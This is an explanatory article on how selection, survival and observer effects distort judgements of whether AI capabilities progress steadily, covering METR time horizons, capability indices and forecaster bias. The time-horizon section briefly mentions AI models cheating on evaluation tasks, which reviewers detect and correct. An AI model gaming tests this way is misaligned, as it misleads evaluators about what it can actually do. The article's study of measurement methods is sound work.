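# Selection and observer effects in judging whether AI capabilities progress steadily

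## How AI progress is measured and by whom

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities means growth in what AI models can do, such as which questions they can answer correctly, what programs they can write and how long a job they can finish without help. People measure this growth indirectly, by testing models and plotting their scores against their release dates. Many of the resulting charts rise with surprising regularity, and investors, governments and forecasters extend the lines into the future.

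However, the models, tasks and people behind those charts are not a random sample. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely to be recorded than others. Other distortions come from observers' expectations, their incentives, and the changes that observation itself causes. Some of these distortions make progress look steadier or faster than it is, and others hide progress. How much of the apparent steadiness is real, rather than a product of how the record was made, depends first on what the charts measure.

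### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Scores usually run from 0% to 100%, so a benchmark can fail to distinguish between models when the tasks are much too hard or too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The far later models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. A benchmark is called saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

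Benchmarks often saturate within a few years, sometimes within months. Scores on the harder benchmarks that replace them are not comparable with the old ones, so, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, they can't be used to draw a long-term trend line. Assessors (anyone who measures, forecasts or publicly judges AI progress) have developed two main solutions, the time horizon and the capability index. They use both mostly to track frontier models, meaning models that were among the most capable when they came out, so a small, cheap model that appears a month after a large one does not count as a step backwards.

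### How a time horizon is computed

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The measure ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled human, which puts two-second and eight-hour tasks on the same scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This indicates how hard a task the model can manage rather than how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

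METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which starts with timing people on the tasks. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses estimates where it lacks reliable timings.

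The AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools and a supporting program that lets it work in steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. To the successes and failures METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With *t* for the human time of a task and *h* for the horizon, one can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

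where β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half, so the horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7. On a 30-minute task the formula gives about 80%, and on an eight-hour task about 20%. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour, which is worth remembering whenever somebody quotes a horizon without its success rate.

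Success rates on individual tasks are more uneven than the curve. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on roughly a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. Two points are enough for a rough estimate. Second Thoughts estimates from the chart that GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six years later, had one of about 50 minutes. That is an increase by a factor of 1,500, or between ten and eleven doublings in 72 months. The horizon therefore doubled about every seven months, which matches the result from METR's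 fitted line.

### How a capability index is computed

A capability index is one number per model, which assessors estimate by placing scores from many benchmarks on a common scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. Each model *m* has a capability C, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

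score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is again the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 2, show what this does.

| Capability of the model | Score on an easy benchmark (D = 1) | Score on a hard benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

Each row is one unit better than the row above. Someone with only the easy benchmark would see gains of 38 points, then 10, then 2, and might conclude that progress was slowing to a stop, while someone with only the hard one would see progress accelerate. The index recovers the equal steps by using models tested on both benchmarks to link the two scales.

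A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Release dates do not enter the calculation, so nothing in it forces capability to rise evenly with time. The frontier still rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method assumes that one number can capture a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues say is false. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their index predicted and worse on one that involves images.

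The two measures are closely related. Across the models that have both, Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's capability on the index. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 converts to about 180 minutes, while METR measured 137. If the index rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. Linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon are therefore much the same finding in different units. They don't quite confirm each other independently, because they come from the same models and similar kinds of tests.

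### What "steady" means

Steady progress means roughly equal gains per unit of time on a stated scale, and without the scale the phrase has no definite content. Suppose the best horizon is one hour in January, two in May, four in September and eight the next January. Counted in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, and progress is accelerating. Counted in doublings, each four-month period brings exactly one, and progress is steady. In general, if a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after T months

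H = H₀ · 2^(T/d), and so log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + T/d

The second equation describes a straight line in T with slope 1/d. A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis therefore means a constant doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking. The same history will look like a slowdown when plotted as scores on a single benchmark near saturation.

Researchers disagree about which scale is right. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

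### The trend in late 2026

The headline figure, a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks, comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the seven-month doubling time METR originally estimated. The record since 2019 has therefore become steeper on a logarithmic scale, and "steady exponential progress" describes the earlier or the recent stretch better than it describes the whole.

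The capability index has also kept rising. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI, and of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. (The published ECI uses the same method as the 0.55 a year above but a different scale, so its numbers are larger.) The change of pace looks bigger at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

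These slopes are more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while single horizons could shift by a factor of two or more. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with no change in the AI models (METR, 2026).

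### Who the assessors are

AI companies measure their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success of the company's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced that figure, because the tasks are the company's internal work. But staff at AI companies commonly hold shares or options whose value depends on investors believing in further progress. Infobae notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited in METR, an outside evaluator.

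Independent evaluators have no such shares but depend on the companies in other ways. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR is funded mainly by philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no cash, from the major AI companies. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR's need for access is probably a stronger tie. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and did so. Google DeepMind paid for Epoch AI's work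 on the capability index, and two of the index's five authors work there.

Evaluators with ties to AI companies sometimes publish findings that are unfavourable to AI products. METR ran a randomised trial in which programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Epoch AI placed two models at the top of its index and then tried them on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard for an employee. Evaluators' ties to companies are a reason to check their figures, but whether those ties bias their judgement is a separate, empirical question.

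Forecasters depend more on interest in AI than on any company. If AI stalled for a decade, far fewer people would read AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project became widely known through *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Academic AI researchers who answer surveys about the field's future are in much the same position as forecasters.

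Sceptics also have an audience to keep. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), an essay in a newsletter that asks readers for paid subscriptions, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with internal data from two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calls the evaluators honest and competent, and the comparison, like METR's chart, should be judged on its data. Still, a writer whose reputation rests on doubting the charts would damage it by finding them sound.

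AI models now also help evaluate AI models. METR uses them to flag suspicious runs for human reviewers.

### Four ways one chart can mislead

Suppose a small firm publishes a chart of how well AI models do bookkeeping. The plotted scores over four quarters are 40, 43, 46 and 49, a gain of three points each time.

The chart could suffer from a selection effect. Perhaps two models came out each quarter, and the makers of the weaker ones refused permission to publish their scores of 38, 31, 40 and 30. With all eight scores included, the quarterly averages would be 39, 37, 43 and 39.5, which show no clear trend. The chart would still be a fair record of the frontier, because the best model of each quarter did improve steadily, but it would badly misrepresent AI models in general.

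An observation selection effect occurs when an observer's existence or position depends on the thing being judged. If twenty firms each charted AI progress in a different trade, and funders dropped the fifteen whose charts went flat, the five surviving firms would all report steady improvement. Having them publish every score would not help, because the missing evidence would belong to firms that no longer exist.

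Observer bias occurs when expectation or interest distorts how a person interprets the evidence they have. Suppose an analyst expects a new model to score 52 on a test, but it scores 44. The analyst suspects a fault in the test, finds one, runs the test again and gets 51. The correction may be sound. But if the first score had been 52, nobody would have looked for faults, including any that had raised the score.

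A feedback effect occurs when measuring something, or expecting a certain result, leads people to change the thing being measured. AI companies see the bookkeeping chart, want to produce the next point on it, and train their models on bookkeeping exercises. The score rises by another three points because the models have become better at bookkeeping. They might not have improved at that pace without the chart, and they may be no better at anything else.

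## When the assessors exist because the trend continued

Of the twenty invented firms that charted AI progress in different trades, only the five with rising charts kept their funding. Scaled up, that example becomes an argument against trusting anyone who tracks AI for a living:

1. People found institutes, build careers and draw charts around technologies that are improving.
2. When a technology stalls, funders and readers lose interest, and most of the people who charted it move on to something else.
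3. At any given time, therefore, most people who chart a technology can look back on years of improvement. This would be true even if each further year of improvement depended on a coin toss.
4. So the steady progress that AI's assessors have watched says little about whether it will continue.

The premises have exceptions. AI research survived two long funding slumps, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and fusion researchers have kept their institutes for decades without a commercial power station. But the premises are plausible enough for most trackers of AI, whose money and audience would shrink in a long stall. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a parallel point about individuals, who are more likely to enter the field if they already expect fast progress. The argument is weakest at its last step, which moves from what assessors have seen to how much their observations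 count as evidence.

### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

The argument comes from an older debate about whether human-level AI is feasible. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, reasoned that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so producing intelligence can't be extremely hard, and engineers should manage it before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out a gap in this reasoning. Intelligence might arise on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it arises on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where it arose.

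Theorists disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and so about whether human evolution is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. Since all evolved observers find that intelligence evolved, the finding doesn't favour easy evolution over hard evolution. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. On this assumption, even before examining any fossils, someone who starts out undecided should consider easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution.

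Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people in numbered rooms, and tails creates a thousand. By self-sampling alone, a person who learns they are in one of the first ten rooms should assign heads a probability of 100/101, because only 1% of people would be in those rooms under tails. Adding self-indication makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before the person learns their room number. Learning it cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is 50%.

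They then look for evidence that doesn't depend on self-indication. Observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but not that it evolved in other lineages. Yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants, which are closer relatives of ours, did too. So evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems probably didn't require enormous luck, though evolving something all these animals share, such as the neuron, could have.

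The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many very improbable steps intelligence requires. If it requires *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so when *n* is large, nearly all successes come near the end of a planet's habitable period. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, with perhaps 1.1 billion left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early, which is roughly (4.5/5.6)⁷. With hundreds of steps, practically none would.

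The institutional version of the argument is an ordinary problem of missing data, so one can work on it without taking sides on self-sampling or self-indication. Where intelligence failed to evolve, nobody exists to report the failure. But the people who would have charted a stalled technology are alive and studying something else, and they or anyone else can look up what happened to it. Octopus intelligence, which evolved without being necessary for our existence, still has a counterpart here in progress that an assessor's survival did not depend on.

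### What the survivors see

Suppose that progress in each of many technologies is either fast or stalled each year, with equal probability and independently of other years. An institute tracks each technology and closes after four years unless at least three of those years were fast. Of the 16 equally likely four-year histories, four contain exactly three fast years and one contains four, so 5 institutes in 16 survive. These five histories cover 20 years, of which 4 × 3 + 4 = 16 were fast. The surviving institutes have therefore seen fast progress in 80% of years, but the chance of fast progress next year is still 50%.

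The survivors' records also look more orderly than the process that produced them. No survivor has had more than one stalled year, so every stall before the fourth year was immediately followed by a fast year. The staff could conclude in good faith that their technology always recovers from setbacks.

How far the survivors' records mislead depends on how many institutes close:

| Fast years needed to survive | Institutes that survive | Fast years in survivors' records | Chance that next year is fast |
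|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 69% | 64% | 50% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 31% | 80% | 50% |
| All 4 | 6% | 100% | 50% |

Financial economists worked out a general version of this model, because they had a similar worry about stock markets. Most estimates of what shares earn came from the United States, whose market had survived the century without interruption. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, examined what such conditioning does to a price record. In the account that Goetzmann (2000), in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, gives of the model, the price follows a Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk, with an average drift and an absorbing lower bound. In symbols,

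p(t) = p(0) + μt + σW(t)

where μ is the average gain per unit of time, σ is the size of the random movements, and W is pure noise. If p ever touches the bound, the market disappears from the record for good. The higher the bound, the more the surviving records overstate μ.

The overstatement is largest early on. For a series with positive drift that survives indefinitely, the expected gain at a height *x* above the bound is μ · coth(μx/σ²). The hyperbolic cotangent, coth, is very large for small inputs and falls towards 1 for large ones. When μx/σ² is 0.5, survivors grow at 2.2 times the true rate, and when it is 2, they grow only 4% faster. The overstatement shrinks with height because a series far above the bound needs less luck to survive. This matches what Brown and colleagues found, that surviving markets have higher average returns at the start of their records than near the end.

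The same pattern appears when a coin toss decides whether each year is fast or stalled. If an institute closes as soon as stalled years outnumber fast ones, it survives in six of the 16 possible four-year histories. The first year is fast in all six, the second and third in four each, and the fourth in three, which is no better than chance.

If METR's chart had owed its existence to a lucky run, we would expect progress to slow once the chart was established. Instead, the doubling time has roughly halved since then. This isn't conclusive, because rising investment could have masked the end of a lucky run, and METR also changed its tasks. But the fastest progress in the record came after METR had committed to the chart, so the chart's existence didn't depend on that progress.

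Finance also offers some evidence on the size of such biases. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected price records from 39 markets. American shares gained 4.3% a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, the most of any country, against a median of 0.8% elsewhere. However, the median gives a tiny market as much weight as a huge one. Goetzmann reports that the markets outside the United States gained 3.39% a year when weighted by the size of their economies, within a percentage point of the American figure.

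Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, doubted that survival explains much of the premium. They derived how the average bias depends on the chance of survival, and found that a large bias requires a probability of market failure that looks unrealistically high given the history of financial markets. In the table above, too, the record is far off only where most institutes close.

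A later estimate falls in between. van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020), in *Is The United States A Lucky Survivor*, used a century of returns from 55 countries to estimate how likely an American investor should have considered a crash. They attribute about 2 of the 6 percentage points by which American shares beat safe investments each year to luck and to investors' gradual learning that crashes were rare. The published version, van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025), *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor*, gives the same one-third share. The failure rate is much harder to establish for technologies than for stock markets, because failed markets usually leave some price records, while there is no chart to find for a trend that nobody plotted.

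### When survival adds nothing

The coin-toss example builds in its own conclusion. Every technology in it has a 50% chance of a fast year, and anyone who knew that would ignore the 80% in the survivors' records. Real assessors don't know the chance and are trying to learn it from the record. Let θ be the unknown chance of a fast year, D the record that the assessor holds, and S the fact that the assessor's institute survived. Bayes' formula gives

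P(θ | D, S) = P(S | D, θ) · P(D | θ) · P(θ) / P(D, S)

Suppose that survival depends only on the record, as when an institute closes unless at least three of four years were fast. Then anyone who has seen a passing record already knows that the institute survived. P(S | D, θ) equals 1 whatever θ is, P(D, S) equals P(D), and the formula reduces to

P(θ | D, S) = P(D | θ) · P(θ) / P(D) = P(θ | D)

Survival drops out of the calculation, so an assessor who has taken the record into account learns nothing more from the fact that a worse record would have closed the institute. This holds only if the prior, P(θ), describes all technologies that someone might have tracked, including those whose institutes closed.

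Suppose half of all technologies are durable, with an 80% chance of fast progress each year, and half are erratic, with a 50% chance. An institute records four years of progress as fast, fast, stalled, fast. The probability of this record is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 10.2% for a durable technology and 6.3% for an erratic one. Institutes survive for 82% of durable technologies and 31% of erratic ones, so 72% of surviving institutes track durable technologies. Among technologies whose institutes survive, the probability of this record is 12.5% for a durable technology (10.2% divided by 82%) and 20% for an erratic one.

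| Method | Prior that the technology is durable | Probability of the record (durable, erratic) | Resulting probability that it is durable | Chance that next year is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore survival | 50% | 10.2%, 6.3% | 62% | 69% |
| Take survival into account throughout | 72% | 12.5%, 20% | 62% | 69% |
| Prior from survivors, full weight on the record | 72% | 10.2%, 6.3% | 81% | 74% |
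| Prior from all technologies, record discounted for survival | 50% | 12.5%, 20% | 38% | 62% |

Forecasters get the same, correct answer whether they ignore survival or take it fully into account. A forecaster who infers from thriving fields that trends usually last, and then adds AI's own good record, counts good records twice and ends up at 81%. The sceptical argument makes the opposite mistake and ends up at 38%. It discounts the record because a survivor was bound to have a good one, but omits the fact that durable technologies are much more likely to have survivors.

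Stambaugh (2011), in *Inference About Survivors*, obtained the same result for investments. In one simulation, an asset disappears if its total return over ten years falls below −10%. Among surviving assets whose true average return is 5% a year, the recorded average is 6.3%, so the records are biased upwards. Yet among surviving assets with a *recorded* average of 5%, the true average is also 5%. The two findings are compatible because the first is conditional on the true average and the second on the recorded average. The second is the relevant one for an assessor, who has a record and wants to infer the truth from it.

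Stambaugh then considered two assets, of which only the better performer survived. The survivor's record was still a fair guide when the assets' true averages were unrelated, but it overstated the true average by 2.7 percentage points when they shared a single unknown one. In the shared-average case, the other asset's lost returns would also have been evidence about the survivor, and the investor knows only that they were worse.

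How much to correct for forgotten stalls depends on how much stalled technologies have in common with AI. If each technology has independent odds of stalling, someone assessing AI can ignore the ones that stalled. If they share causes, such as ideas getting harder to find, then each forgotten stall is missing evidence about AI. The truth is probably in between, in which case a full correction would go too far. Stambaugh finds that subtracting the usual estimate of survival bias, roughly 2% to 3% a year in studies of hedge funds, is generally too severe. That subtraction would be right only if all funds had the same expected return and nobody had any prior idea what it was.

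### Catastrophes that nobody could have observed

A similar dispute concerns natural disasters. No species can find in its past an event that wiped it out. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow, and argued that it leads us to underestimate the risk of such events when we rely on the historical record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant.

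In the example under dispute, each generation has a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Take P = 1/2 and Q = 1/10. Histories in which life survives will contain few eruptions, because each one would probably have been fatal. Their expected frequency is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

so the true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors' record suggests. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. A long period of survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and this evidence cancels the correction exactly. Once people have counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal has no further bearing on P, because it depends only on the count and on Q. If they observe a frequency of 1/11 over many generations, they should believe that the chance is close to 1/11. Thomas diagnoses base-rate neglect in those who say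 otherwise, and it is the same error that produced the 38% in the table above.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's record from a distance and whose existence never depended on it. The Martian and the Earthling know the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. AI assessors can take a version of this test. Hand METR's data to a historian of shipbuilding, whose job is safe whatever AI does. If the historian and METR's staff start from the same prior, they should make the same forecast, and the fact that METR might not exist without the trend makes no difference. (It could still affect how honestly METR reads its data, but that is observer bias, a separate problem.)

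Thomas concedes that the full argument depends on contested choices about when to match one's beliefs to known chances, because fatal eruptions change how many observers there are. The institutional version mostly avoids this difficulty, since just as many people are alive whether a technology stalls or keeps progressing.

Another of Thomas's examples, however, counts against many AI forecasts. A researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher could probably have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be good evidence. Someone who judges AI by its own record is in much the same position as the Earthling with the eruptions,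 but someone who judges it by technologies famous for their long improvement has chosen cases by their outcome, as the researcher did with the centenarians.

### Moore's law and other famous successes

The usual example of a long-lived trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters cite it as a reason to expect exponential trends in AI to last. But it is famous because it lasted for decades (and chipmakers treated it as a target, which few other industries had). If the doublings had stopped after six years, hardly anybody outside the industry would have heard of it.

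Sceptics choose their examples too. *scaling laws and likely limits to ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that both sides of the debate use historical comparisons, and that the sceptical publication AI Snake Oil cites the end of scaling for processors and aircraft speeds. Computer chips can therefore be an example of a trend that lasted or one that ended, depending on which property one plots.

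The method of van Binsbergen and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison matters. They treat experience from elsewhere as a pseudo-sample, an imaginary record that the observer holds before looking at the case in hand. If the pseudo-sample contains *a* fast years and *b* stalled ones, and the real record has *y* fast years out of *n*, the estimated chance of a fast year is

(y + a) / (n + a + b)

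In an invented example for AI, all seven years since GPT-2 count as fast, and the comparison technologies count as ten years of evidence. If those technologies represent technologies in general and were fast half the time, the estimate is (7 + 5)/17, or 71%. If they are famous successes that were fast 80% of the time, it is (7 + 8)/17, or 88%. After seventy fast years, the estimates would be 94% and 98%, and the choice of comparison technologies would hardly matter. Van Binsbergen and colleagues find the same pattern with crashes, where other countries' experience matters more for Estonia than for the United States. Estonia has 23 years of data, which is still longer than AI's modern record.

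One can avoid famous comparisons by asking only how long the trend has already lasted. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, does this for a reader who treats AI as a total mystery. It arrives at about seven more years on average, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The second figure fits a Pareto distribution, under which a trend that has lasted T years lasts at least *t* more with probability

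(T / (T + t))^k

With *T* = 7, *t* = 2 and *k* = 1, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The median remaining time is seven years, and the mean is infinite. But *k* describes how quickly trends in general die out, so the estimate again depends on the base rate. With *k* = 2, the chance of an end within two years rises to 40% and the median falls to about three years. Someone who estimated *k* from famous trends would get too low a value and expect AI's trend to last too long.

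*Straight lines on graphs*, an essay about the regularity of AI progress, reports that most people who now trust straight trend lines began as sceptics and changed their minds when the lines predicted events better than they did. This is a sound way to learn about AI, but it is much weaker evidence that straight lines are reliable in general, because people who trusted a line that went flat have little reason to write essays about it. Each new convert also adds little evidence, since they have all been watching the same few lines.

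Measuring the pace of technology as a whole by its famous fields can also make progress look slower than it is. Fields chosen because they once improved unusually fast will usually improve more slowly afterwards, and such a selection leaves out fields that are speeding up now but were not yet famous when it was made.

A fairer comparison would start from a past date, list the technologies people were tracking then, and follow all of them, including those everyone later forgot. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond's formula for forecasting errors, for example, draws on dozens of technologies. Someone must still decide where each record begins. Goetzmann describes this problem in emerging stock markets, many of which had attracted Western investors long before, lost their attention and later regained it. Analysts often started their data at the comeback. In the 11 markets with earlier data, returns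 averaged 1.3% a year before the comeback and 23.7% after it.

AI is also a re-emerged field. METR's chart begins in 2019, so it leaves out the funding slumps that a chart starting in the 1950s would include. Goetzmann allows that the economies of those 11 countries may have changed, and advises checking this before relying on the later data alone. For AI, the case for a real change is strong, since today's models use methods and amounts of computing power that earlier researchers did not have. But the earlier decades show that a field can look promising, attract money and then stall for years.

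## Which forecasters are heard, and how their forecasts have scored

Even in a field that keeps its funding, the public hears only some forecasts. Optimists may be more likely than pessimists to become AI researchers. Early dates may be published more often than late ones, and a forecaster who correctly predicts one surprising event may become famous for it. These effects would make the forecasts the public hears bolder than the views of well-informed people in general. If they leave us with forecasters who expect too much, AI should have reached most milestones later than those forecasters predicted, which can be checked.

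### Optimists in the field

Suppose half of all students expect human-level AI in 2040 and half in 2080, and they never change their minds. If 30% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists go into AI research, three quarters of researchers will expect 2040, and the average date will be 2050 among researchers, compared with 2060 among students. If the same percentages of optimistic and pessimistic researchers then specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, the specialists' average will be 2044, even though nobody has reasoned badly or been dishonest.

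AI Impacts looked for this pattern in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions about human-level AI named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field. The samples are small, with only 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by others. AGI researchers supply nearly a third of these statements, so averaging them gives a small specialty a lot of weight.

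The groups' forecasts fall in the order that selection bias would produce, but differences in expertise could produce the same order. People who study general AI might know more about when it will arrive. AI Impacts acknowledges this and suggests that the biases are probably no larger than the gaps between the groups. But if expertise makes people more cautious, the bias could be larger than the gap, because that caution would offset part of the selection effect.

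Comparisons among AI researchers offer a weak test of the expertise explanation. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the answers. If knowledge of AI pulled people strongly towards early or late dates, the most experienced researchers' answers should have stood out. However, these comparisons used groups of only 36 to 65 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

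AI Impacts also notes that the bias arises only where forecasts rely on personal judgement. An optimist and a pessimist who fit METR's straight line to the same data will get the same doubling time, although they may disagree about how far to extend the line.

### Early dates in print

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect that early dates for human-level AI are more likely to be recorded than late ones. In one example, ten authors each write a book about the world in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it, and the other five have no reason to mention it. Somebody who collects predictions from these books will find only five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is 2050.

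Careless recording can also distort a collection of forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI dataset included Kurzweil's prediction that one would, but omitted Kapor's prediction that none would. In another case, people had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". An earlier version of the dataset recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and left out the others, so the 70-year figure came more from the question than from anyone's opinion.

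Motives also affect which forecasts are published. People who expect human-level AI within a decade are more worried or excited about it than people who expect it in a century, so they write more, and publishers probably prefer what they write. But people also like to state opinions that they think others don't share, which should bring very late dates into print as well as very early ones.

Surveys should suffer less from this bias, because respondents answer the questions they are given, usually anonymously and with little effort. AI Impacts therefore used the gap between surveys and public statements to estimate the size of the bias. The median dates from surveys were later by less than a decade, which AI Impacts calls a very rough estimate. A correction of that size is modest for a forecast several decades ahead but would be very large for a forecast of 2030.

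Surveys are also subject to selection, since people can decline to take part. Only 15% of the researchers that Grace and colleagues reached in 2023 responded. The team tried to keep opinions about AI from influencing who responded. They offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, and their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents.

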